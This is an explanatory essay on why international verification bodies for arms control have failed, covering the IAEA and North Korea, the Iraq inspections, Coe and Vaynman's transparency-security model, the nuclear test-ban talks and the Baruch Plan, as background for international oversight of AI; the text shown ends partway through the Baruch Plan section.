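# Why proposed international verification bodies fail, and what that means for AI oversight

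## What a verification body does and how one can fail to be built

A verification body is a standing international organisation that monitors an agreement between states and reports on whether they keep it. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes do not use their nuclear material to make bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work for the ban on chemical weapons. Governments have proposed such bodies for other dangerous technologies too, but many were never created. Interest in this record has grown because some researchers want international checks on artificial intelligence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the nuclear cases, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues,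 2024) compares five security agreements.

The failures are puzzling because the governments involved often agreed about the danger. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons but created no organisation to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that deals to limit weapons are rare, even though they would spare both sides the cost of an arms race. Part of the explanation is that a government gives up very little by declaring a technology dangerous, while accepting a verification body means admitting foreign inspectors, paying a yearly bill, and risking a public finding that it has broken its word.

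### Evidence and judgement

Verification means gathering information about whether a party is keeping an agreement, then using it to judge compliance. This is roughly the definition in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Monitoring is only the first step. For example, recording a tremor with a seismometer is monitoring. Verification also requires someone to decide whether the tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, and whether the treaty forbids that kind of bomb.

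Countries can agree on what was observed and still disagree about whether it violates a treaty. In the early 1980s the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country, facing outward, and this one was neither. The Soviet Union did not deny that the radar existed. It argued that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" broad enough to include the site. The dispute ended only when the Soviet government admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf (2019) recount the episode in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* and describe compliance assessments as "almost always a matter of judgment".

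The Americans found the radar by what treaties call national technical means. This is a state's own monitoring from outside, with tools such as satellites, radars and seismometers, and it does not need the consent of the state observed. Negotiators have kept the term vague. UNIDIR calls it a euphemism for every source of information a state has, including its intelligence services. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, complained that the US–Soviet missile treaties defined much more obscure items in great detail but left each side to interpret this central one.

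Satellites cannot see inside buildings, so many treaties add inspectors. A routine inspection follows a schedule, which gives the host time to prepare. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site that another party suspects. It amounts to an accusation, and treaties regulate it closely. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's governing body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, it needs a vote in favour, so a suspected state can escape inspection if enough members abstain. UNIDIR reported in 2003 that states had seldom used challenge inspections and had not abused them.

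No combination of these methods catches every violation, so governments look for adequate verification, meaning monitoring that leaves no more uncertainty than they are willing to accept. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has judged adequacy by whether it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Paul Nitze, who had advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Imperfect monitoring can also deter cheating, because a government that plans to cheat cannot know whether or when the others will notice.

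How much verification is adequate is a political judgement that depends on the relationship between the parties. Adversaries see even a small or accidental breach as dangerous, while friendly governments accept much less checking. The same inspection plan can therefore satisfy one government and seem worthless to another. Governments also dispute breaches that may have little military importance. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the Krasnoyarsk radar mattered militarily, since it was unsuitable for guiding a missile defence, but the United States pursued the case forcefully because it raised doubts about Soviet compliance with all its other commitments.

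### From declaration to response

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA in 1992 and 1993 went through every stage of a verification body's work in just over a year.

Verification starts with a state's declaration of what it holds. North Korea's safeguards agreement, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the country's nuclear material, took effect on 10 April 1992. On 4 May the government submitted its initial report on that material, according to the IAEA's *Report dated 16 September 1993 by the Director General* (1993). Even a false declaration has some value because, as Baker notes, it forces a dishonest state to tell a detailed lie, which is easier to disprove than a vague one.

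Monitoring and inspection then test the declaration. At nuclear sites, inspectors count items, weigh containers, take samples for a laboratory, and leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has touched the material since. Inspections under the North Korean agreement began in May 1992, and the findings suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared. The agency asked for more information and for access to two sites that seemed connected to nuclear waste, and the government refused. According to the IAEA, its Director General then called for a "special inspection" in February 1993, and North Korea refused again. A special inspection is similar to a challenge inspection, except that the agency itself requests it.

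The next step is a finding. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors concluded that North Korea was not complying with its agreement. The board consists of member states, so governments made the formal judgement, not the inspectors. No one had seen inside the two sites, but many treaties treat the refusal of a compulsory inspection as a possible violation in itself.

In the same decision, the board referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which is as far as the IAEA can go. The agency supplies information, as Wasil and colleagues stress, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

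The last stage is the response, which in this case was mild. North Korea had announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In May 1993 the Council passed Resolution 825, urging North Korea to cooperate with the agency, and in June the United States opened direct talks, according to a timeline by the US broadcaster VOA. Detecting discrepancies is a verification body's job, and the agency had found one within a year of starting inspections under the 1992 agreement. But it still had not seen the two sites, and it could not gain access on its own.

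### Failing to start and failing to last

A proposed body can fail at several points. The plainest failure is that negotiators never agree on a text.

Other proposals become signed treaties but never take legal effect, usually because a government whose ratification, or formal acceptance at home, is required does not ratify. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a limit on long-range nuclear forces, in 1979, and the United States and Russia signed START II in 1993, but neither treaty came into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force either, although it already has an organisation in Vienna and a worldwide network of sensors that monitors for nuclear explosions. Its on-site inspections, which would investigate suspicious signals, cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

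Other arrangements start and then collapse. Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive IAEA inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The deal took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran then began to cut back its compliance. The IAEA survived, but the deal it was verifying collapsed. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010 on long-range nuclear weapons, lasted longer. Its inspections had been available for more than a decade when Russia halted them in August 2022, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. A "stillborn regime" is a set of rules or a body that governments never agreed on, that never took legal effect, or that collapsed soon after it began. The Iran deal fits this definition, but New START lasted too long to qualify.

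A rule can also be in force without a body to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to produce or stockpile biological weapons. A state that suspects another of a breach can consult that state or complain to the Security Council, but the convention has no organisation to send to investigate. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the convention, and it took defectors to expose it.

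A ban can work without an organisation to verify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, has no such organisation, and UNIDIR's survey of the major treaties lists no procedure for disputes or enforcement under it. Yet Baker finds no clear case of a violation of any of the nuclear test bans. The US–Soviet missile treaties also had no independent organisation. Each side collected its own evidence, drew its own conclusions and took its complaints to a joint commission. Such arrangements can work where each state can observe enough on its own. Distant sensors can detect much less about a germ laboratory than about a nuclear explosion, so the absence of inspectors matters more for a ban on biological weapons.

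Four attempts, spread over eighty years, show the range of outcomes.

| Case | Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | A UN authority to own or manage dangerous atomic activities, and to license and inspect the rest | No agreement; the UN dissolved the negotiating commission in 1952 |
| Verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | 1995–2001 | Compulsory declarations, visits and investigations under a new organisation | The United States rejected the draft in July 2001; the talks ended without a protocol |
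| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | A ban on all nuclear explosions, with a sensor network and on-site inspections | Signed but not in force; the sensors operate |
| UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace | From 2004 | Common rules for how states behave in computer networks | Voluntary norms, with no body to judge breaches |

### Why causes are hard to read from failures

Political scientists have studied the international institutions that exist far more than the ones that do not. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) tried to correct this in *International Nonregimes*. A "regime" is a set of agreed rules for some area of international life. They define a nonregime as a cross-border policy area in which at least three countries have their own policies but no multilateral agreement coordinates what governments do. They sort nonregimes by how far efforts to reach an agreement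 got. In type A, nobody makes a serious attempt, as with the protection of coral reefs. In type B, negotiations begin and stall, as they did for years over a forest treaty. In type C, governments abandon the negotiations.

The scheme fits the Baruch Plan well, as a type C. It fits the other cases less well because it is meant for missing treaties. Dimitrov and colleagues count even an ineffective regime as a regime, so their sample would exclude the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without a verifier. The test-ban treaty is a borderline case because it has been signed but is not in force.

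Other research counts organisations that were created and later ended. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015, through formal dissolution, merger, replacement by a successor or ten years of inactivity. They lasted 23 years on average. Large organisations are more durable, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only twenty-one major ones that have ended since 1815. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds in *What Kills International Organizations?* that external shocks are a leading reason organisations end. These counts begin at an organisation's founding, so they leave out bodies that governments proposed but never created. The failure rate measured from the proposal must therefore be higher than 39 per cent, but nobody knows by how much because there is no register of proposals.

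None of this gives us a tested list of reasons why verification bodies fail. The four cases in the table are too few to provide one by themselves, and each involved several obstacles, so it is easy to pick the obstacle that suits an argument and call it the cause.

Industry's worries about inspection are not enough on their own to stop a verification body. The chemical industry had such worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention, but governments set up the convention's inspectorate anyway, and by UNIDIR's account the fears did not come true. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the biological weapons ban because of concern about proprietary information. That concern may still have been decisive in combination with something else, but studying the biological talks alone would not show whether it was enough by itself or only in combination.

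Dimitrov and colleagues make the same complaint about research on successes, which "has no control groups". Scholars had credited networks of scientific experts with bringing about environmental treaties, but the same kind of network worked on coral reefs and no treaty followed. Dimitrov and colleagues propose testing a suspected cause in two ways. It should differ between otherwise similar cases with different outcomes, and it should recur in otherwise different cases with the same outcome. They would also leave out cases where the parties had nothing to gain from agreement, since nobody should expect a treaty there.

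Even this is better at ruling out causes than at proving one. If a condition is necessary for success, every successful body will have it, but many failed ones may have it too, because they lacked something else. In their six examples, the obstacles clustered by subject: the structure of the bargaining problem in arms control, domestic politics in economic regulation, and gaps in scientific knowledge in environmental policy. They acknowledge that with only two examples per subject, this may be coincidence. If the pattern is real, it complicates drawing lessons for AI from weapons treaties, because AI is both a commercial product and a military technology.

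## Why states refuse inspection: the trade-off between transparency and security

Governments sometimes refuse inspectors even when they are keeping their promises. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the fact that inspectors see more than they came to check. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason arms control is rare.

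The more common explanation is that each side expects the other to arm in secret, so neither limits its own arms. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete. A government can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side look wherever it likes, and then trust hardly matters. Their theory tries to explain why governments so seldom do this.

### The two requirements

The theory is a bargaining game between two states, A and B. B might arm itself, and A wants to prevent that. In each round, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes some costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all these actions as conflict. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept A's offer, and whether to invest in new weapons. If the investment fails, B has to pay again to retry.

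State A can always watch state B from outside by national technical means. Coe and Vaynman call this unilateral monitoring, and a deal that relies on it alone is "closed". An "open" deal also includes cooperative monitoring, which needs B's consent. B might admit inspectors, allow flights over its territory or hand over records.

Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates it or resorts to conflict. Both outcomes waste resources that the two could have shared. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A gives it better terms in return. An open deal has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency: A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B does better by complying. The second is security: A must not learn so much from monitoring that it would rather attack or out-arm B than keep the deal.

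Coe and Vaynman turn each requirement into an inequality. The table gives the symbols in simplified notation, with invented values as an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next round counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| T | Total value to share over all rounds, 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| λ | Chance that one round of investment gives B the new weapon | 0.2 |
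| k | Cost to B of one round of investment | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | 0.4 without inspections |
| F | Value of conflict to A while B is open to monitoring | 6, plus whatever A gains from inspections |
| P | What B gets if A catches it cheating while it is open | 3, minus whatever B loses from inspections |
| C | What B gets if the deal ends while B is closed and still unarmed | 3 |
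| N | Value of conflict to B once it has the new weapon | 8 |
| S | What the deal saves: T − F − P | 1 |

The transparency condition deals with secret cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right side is B's incentive to cheat. By investing k now, B gets a chance λ of having N in the next round instead of P. The left side is what B risks. S is the most that A can offer as a reward for compliance, and B loses it if the investment works and the new weapon becomes obvious, or if the investment fails and A detects it. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left side and makes cheating less attractive.

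The security condition deals with walking out openly:

1 + δF − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ T

Each side can leave the deal. A can attack in the next round while B is still open to inspection, which is worth δF. B can shut out the inspectors and start arming, which costs k and leads to N if the investment works or C if it does not. The 1 is the value of the current round, which the two sides have already divided by the time B can act. If these two options are together worth more than T, no division of T will keep both sides in the deal. Better monitoring makes the deal harder to sustain here, because whatever A learns about B's defences raises F.

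Suppose inspectors learned nothing useful except whether B was complying. F would then stay the same however closely they looked, and the security condition would always hold, because two sides without a deal cannot end up with more than there is to share. A and B could increase monitoring until the transparency condition held too. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible in this case, even without perfect detection, so mistrust alone cannot explain why a deal fails. A deal is possible even if B can arm quickly and A responds slowly. With close enough monitoring, A would see B's cheating at once and respond no more slowly than it would without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

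### An illustrative example

With the values in the table, A would rather fight than let B arm. Conflict gives A 6 and B 3, which wastes 1 of the 10 available.

The first case is a closed deal, in which the chance of detecting cheating is 0.4. The left side of the transparency condition is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) × 1, or about 0.47. The right side is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1, or 0.8. Because the left side is smaller, B would cheat, so A needs inspections. If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, a detection chance of about 0.86 would be enough to deter B.

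Now suppose that each unit of added detection shifts 0.2 of conflict value from B to A, so that going from 0.4 to 0.9 shifts 0.1. The transparency condition then requires detection of at least 0.89, slightly more than before, because A expects more from fighting and so will promise B less. The security condition allows detection up to about 0.96, so a deal is possible at any level between the two.

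If each unit of detection shifts 0.5 instead, A needs an inspection level of at least 0.93, but B can tolerate at most 0.62. No level satisfies both, even though conflict still wastes 1 and both sides would gain by avoiding it. A deal becomes impossible once the shift per unit exceeds roughly 0.23. This limit is low because the exits are worth 9.9 even before the inspectors learn anything, which leaves only 0.1 to spare.

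The model simplifies by assuming that inspections produce no false alarms and cost nothing to run, and that each state acts as a single decision-maker. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that similar results hold when both sides can arm and monitor. They do not measure the shift for any real case, and they judge whether a trade-off was severe from what officials wrote and said at the time.

### What makes the trade-off severe

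Weapons that a state can make quickly, in small buildings, or in plants that resemble civilian ones need more intrusive inspection. Lower limits also need closer monitoring, because one hidden bomb makes little difference when a state is allowed a hundred but a great deal of difference under a total ban.

How much an inspection threatens a state's security depends on what else inspectors can see at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Verifying the first means visiting reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few and work slowly. Verifying the second could mean searching many military bases for work that looks like ordinary explosives testing. They use the same reasoning to explain the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants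 but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Inspecting those bases could have given the United States a list of targets, although critics saw their exclusion as a loophole.

A secretive state has more to lose from any inspection than one with a free press and privately owned factories. During the Cold War, the United States therefore usually demanded inspections, while the Soviet Union usually refused them as espionage. It did not oppose all inspections, however. In 1959 the Soviet government accepted them in Antarctica, where they threatened none of its military secrets.

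### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and dismantle its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Unilateral monitoring was not enough. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the war, and it went on hiding most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces because they were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security. On captured recordings of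 Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American leaders mostly took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman take much of their account of Iraq from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. It is probably their best evidence, because it shows a government weighing the trade-off in private. Koblentz found no support for the usual alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. They note that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search after the invasion, established that the weapons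 were gone. But the group did its work after Iraq's government had fallen. The United States, which was supporting coups, might also have found other reasons to keep up the pressure.

### Warships but not armies

The years between the world wars provide a more controlled comparison, because the same governments succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others. Treaties signed at Washington and London limited the size, total tonnage and guns of the great powers' large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any.

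The naval treaties had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns, and French and American officials thought much the same.

Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers and an aircraft factory could switch from passenger planes to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and even the French admitted that the supervision had worked. But the British did not want to be inspected themselves. Their stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little Britain could do to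 keep that promise. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

One rival explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little evidence of this in the British and American records. Governments argued about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

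### Missiles in the Cold War

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missile and bomber forces at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either, because a Soviet inspector might learn about the design of US warheads. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, a similar limit with no inspectors. By then satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. Inspections may not have been the only obstacle in 1964, because the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers.

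In the negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles, the trade-off between transparency and security went from severe to mild. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans gradually realised that the rule would apply to them too. Critics in Washington called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. They could also have demanded to see factories working on stealth aircraft. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

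The hardest technical problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but different-sized second stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the container. This let inspectors recognise an SS-20 while learning almost nothing about an SS-25. The Soviet side was still concerned that the scanner might reveal too much, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

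The scanner explains only part of the change. The Soviet leadership also decided that much of its secrecy protected nothing important. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see the disorganised state of Soviet divisions, "all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the American proposal allowed them only as far as the gates. The leaders' view of Soviet military secrets had changed in three years, although the secrets were no less valuable than before. Mikhail Gorbachev also had his own reasons for wanting more control over his generals. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, accept that the trade-off depends on what each government believes it needs to keep secret, and that these beliefs can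 change.

The trade-off has mattered in settings as different as Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, so we cannot infer from them how often the trade-off decides the outcome. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, which makes the cases important but not necessarily typical.

### A third party as monitor

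An independent organisation could in principle remove the trade-off, because its inspectors would see everything but tell A only whether B was complying. This is one of the best arguments for an international verification body over inspections that rivals carry out on each other.

Third-party inspection works only if both states trust the inspectors. The state seeking verification has to believe that they will report any violation they find. The inspected state has to believe that they will keep everything else secret, and that the other state's spies have not joined the team. The UN inspectors in Iraq were a third party, but the CIA's use of them gave Saddam good reason to suspect American influence over the inspections.

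### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over inspections arose in the negotiations that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in Geneva in 1958 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Tests in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but underground tests could resemble earthquakes. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, experts expected a good network of stations to identify at least 90 per cent of seismic events of five kilotons or more. The unexplained events might still lead to as many as 100 requests for inspection a year.

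In test-ban talks in August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year against an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev again offered two or three. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, calls this a political concession, since the Soviet position was that no inspections were necessary.

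Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer. The US negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed the number of inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side came away thinking that Washington would settle for two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. President Kennedy corrected the figure in his reply, but Soviet negotiators continued to cite the lower one.

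By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. It argued that without them the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that March that critics thought advances in seismology had made the demand unreasonable. In April the Western governments tried to obscure the difference between the two sides' figures by proposing a total for several years. The press put the total at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. That was very close to the Soviet figure, but on 15 July Khrushchev told the Western envoys in Moscow that he would no longer allow any inspections.

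The envoys turned without argument to a narrower draft from the previous year, and within ten days the three governments had initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspectors. In August, the month of the signing, the US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing a series of larger underground tests. A treaty covering every kind of test did not come until 1996.

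Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this outcome, in which states reached a deal wherever unilateral monitoring was good enough and not otherwise. Soviet fears of espionage had some basis. An internal paper for ACDA in 1963 noted that access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and improve the American ability to strike Soviet forces first.

The theory explains less well why the two sides disagreed over the number of visits. If the Soviets could safely offer three a year, it is hard to see how four or even seven would have told the Americans much more about Soviet missile bases. It is just as hard to see why three would have left the United States in danger when seven would not. Three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither figure came from a seismologist.

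### Who sets the standard of proof

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Nancy Gallagher (1990) finds that governments agree on verification when the important players, at home and abroad, want the treaty and believe that workable verification will not cost too much. She gives two reasons for failure. The first, which is close to Coe and Vaynman's, is that rivals checking each other are tempted to cheat or spy, and stable arrangements are hard to design. The second is that opponents of a treaty use verification to block it by making this design problem worse.

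Scientists can say how small an explosion a network will detect and how often it will raise a false alarm, but they cannot say how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. The argument over "decoupling" shows how opponents of a test ban can use this limit. A state can muffle the tremor from a bomb by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. The effect is real, but using it to hide a test requires suitable rock, a huge excavation and no leaks of radioactive gas. As Daley describes the debate, opponents assumed that a cheater would manage all of this, and they treated any remaining possibility of a hidden test as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

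The official American standard for verification also became stricter. Paul Nitze's version concerned only militarily significant violations. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts that during the later START talks on long-range weapons, Secretary of State James Baker said verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. The same monitoring system could therefore meet Nitze's standard and fail Baker's.

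*The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later talks about limiting nuclear tests, is blunter than Gallagher. It accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw. It argues that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several US administrations to face the real question, rather than whether adequate verification was feasible. The article takes a side, but the Reagan administration's own position supports its argument. Gallagher notes that the administration announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily.

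Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because of the trade-off between transparency and security. Hawks and doves disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much it would matter. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, both governments could settle that disagreement by adopting whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious hawk demanded.

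Coe and Vaynman's reply is a good answer to hawks who want proof, but those who want no treaty can always ask for something more. Their own appendix gives evidence of this: the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. More access would not have saved those proposals, because they were meant to be rejected. The word "only" in Coe and Vaynman's reply therefore seems too strong, although their theory still better explains why Saddam closed his palaces or why Britain hid its empty arsenals.

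The two problems can also make each other worse. Daley describes this cycle in the context of limits on AI. Fear of espionage leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. That requires more intrusive inspection, which revives the fear of espionage.

### Uncertainty about the other side

The players in Coe and Vaynman's model know almost everything about each other, including how much B would gain by arming. A is unsure only whether B has started. Real governments are much less sure of their rivals' motives, and Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) examines this uncertainty. She has collected about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713 and asks why some include intrusive inspections while others rely on little more than self-reporting.

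She argues that political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass unrest, makes other governments less certain of their beliefs about it, and that this makes agreements more likely. The usual view is that uncertainty is bad for cooperation. By uncertainty she means a belief close to even odds, so a government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat, or 90 per cent sure it would comply, is not uncertain in this sense.

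How much monitoring two governments agree to depends on what they first expected of each other. Governments that expected each other to behave had no need of a formal agreement, but once they begin to have doubts, they hedge by signing one with light monitoring, such as exchanges of information. Governments that expected each other to cheat saw no point in an agreement. If one of them begins to think the other might have changed, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring in case it hasn't.

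The INF Treaty is Vaynman's leading example of the second path. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Neither side trusted the other, and three months later they signed a treaty with some of the most intrusive inspections either had ever accepted.

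The case also fits Coe and Vaynman's earlier explanation, in which better inspection methods and a new Soviet view of secrecy made the trade-off less severe. The two accounts are compatible, since a government that begins to doubt its old view of a rival still needs a form of inspection it can accept. But if Vaynman is right, governments do not have to wait for good relations before proposing a verification body. They may do better to have a workable inspection plan ready when a rival's politics shift. An American laboratory did this when it began studying factory-gate monitoring in late 1983, after the first INF talks had broken down.

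## Who gives up what first: the Baruch Plan

Even an inspection plan acceptable to both sides has to put its steps in some order, and that order matters most when only one side has the weapon. In 1946, the United States had a handful of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was trying to build its first. That January, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls.

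### An authority that would own the mines

That same month the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what safeguards the country would need. The committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the atomic expertise. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

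The consultants unanimously rejected their first idea, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Most of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for bombs, so an inspector learns little from finding a plant and has to judge what its owners mean to do with the product. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and the consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium separation plant.

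The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also questioned whether good scientists would want a job that consisted of looking for other people's bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and they would not know to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to start a secret programme itself.

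The Acheson-Lilienthal Report instead proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should own the uranium mines, because nobody could make atomic explosives without uranium and rich deposits were rare. The Authority would also own the plants that made material for bombs, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still run safer activities under licence, such as small research reactors and some power stations.

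Ownership would make inspection simpler because inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the ore is for. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects plants it does not own.

One technical weakness of the scheme was that the licensed power stations were supposed to run on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a government could reverse this with a large effort. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode written partly with AI in mind, reports that other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical and that it has never worked as the consultants hoped.

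The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse, and did not expect a UN guard to stop a determined government from seizing its plants. The Authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could seize those on theirs.

### Two plans in one week

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, recounts that Baruch promised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing to disclose nothing without safeguards, and that its chairman agreed in return to skip the confirmation hearing. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he changed it.

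Baruch presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and added punishments that no state could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the control system was working effectively and the punishments were in place. The treaty would specify the other stages.

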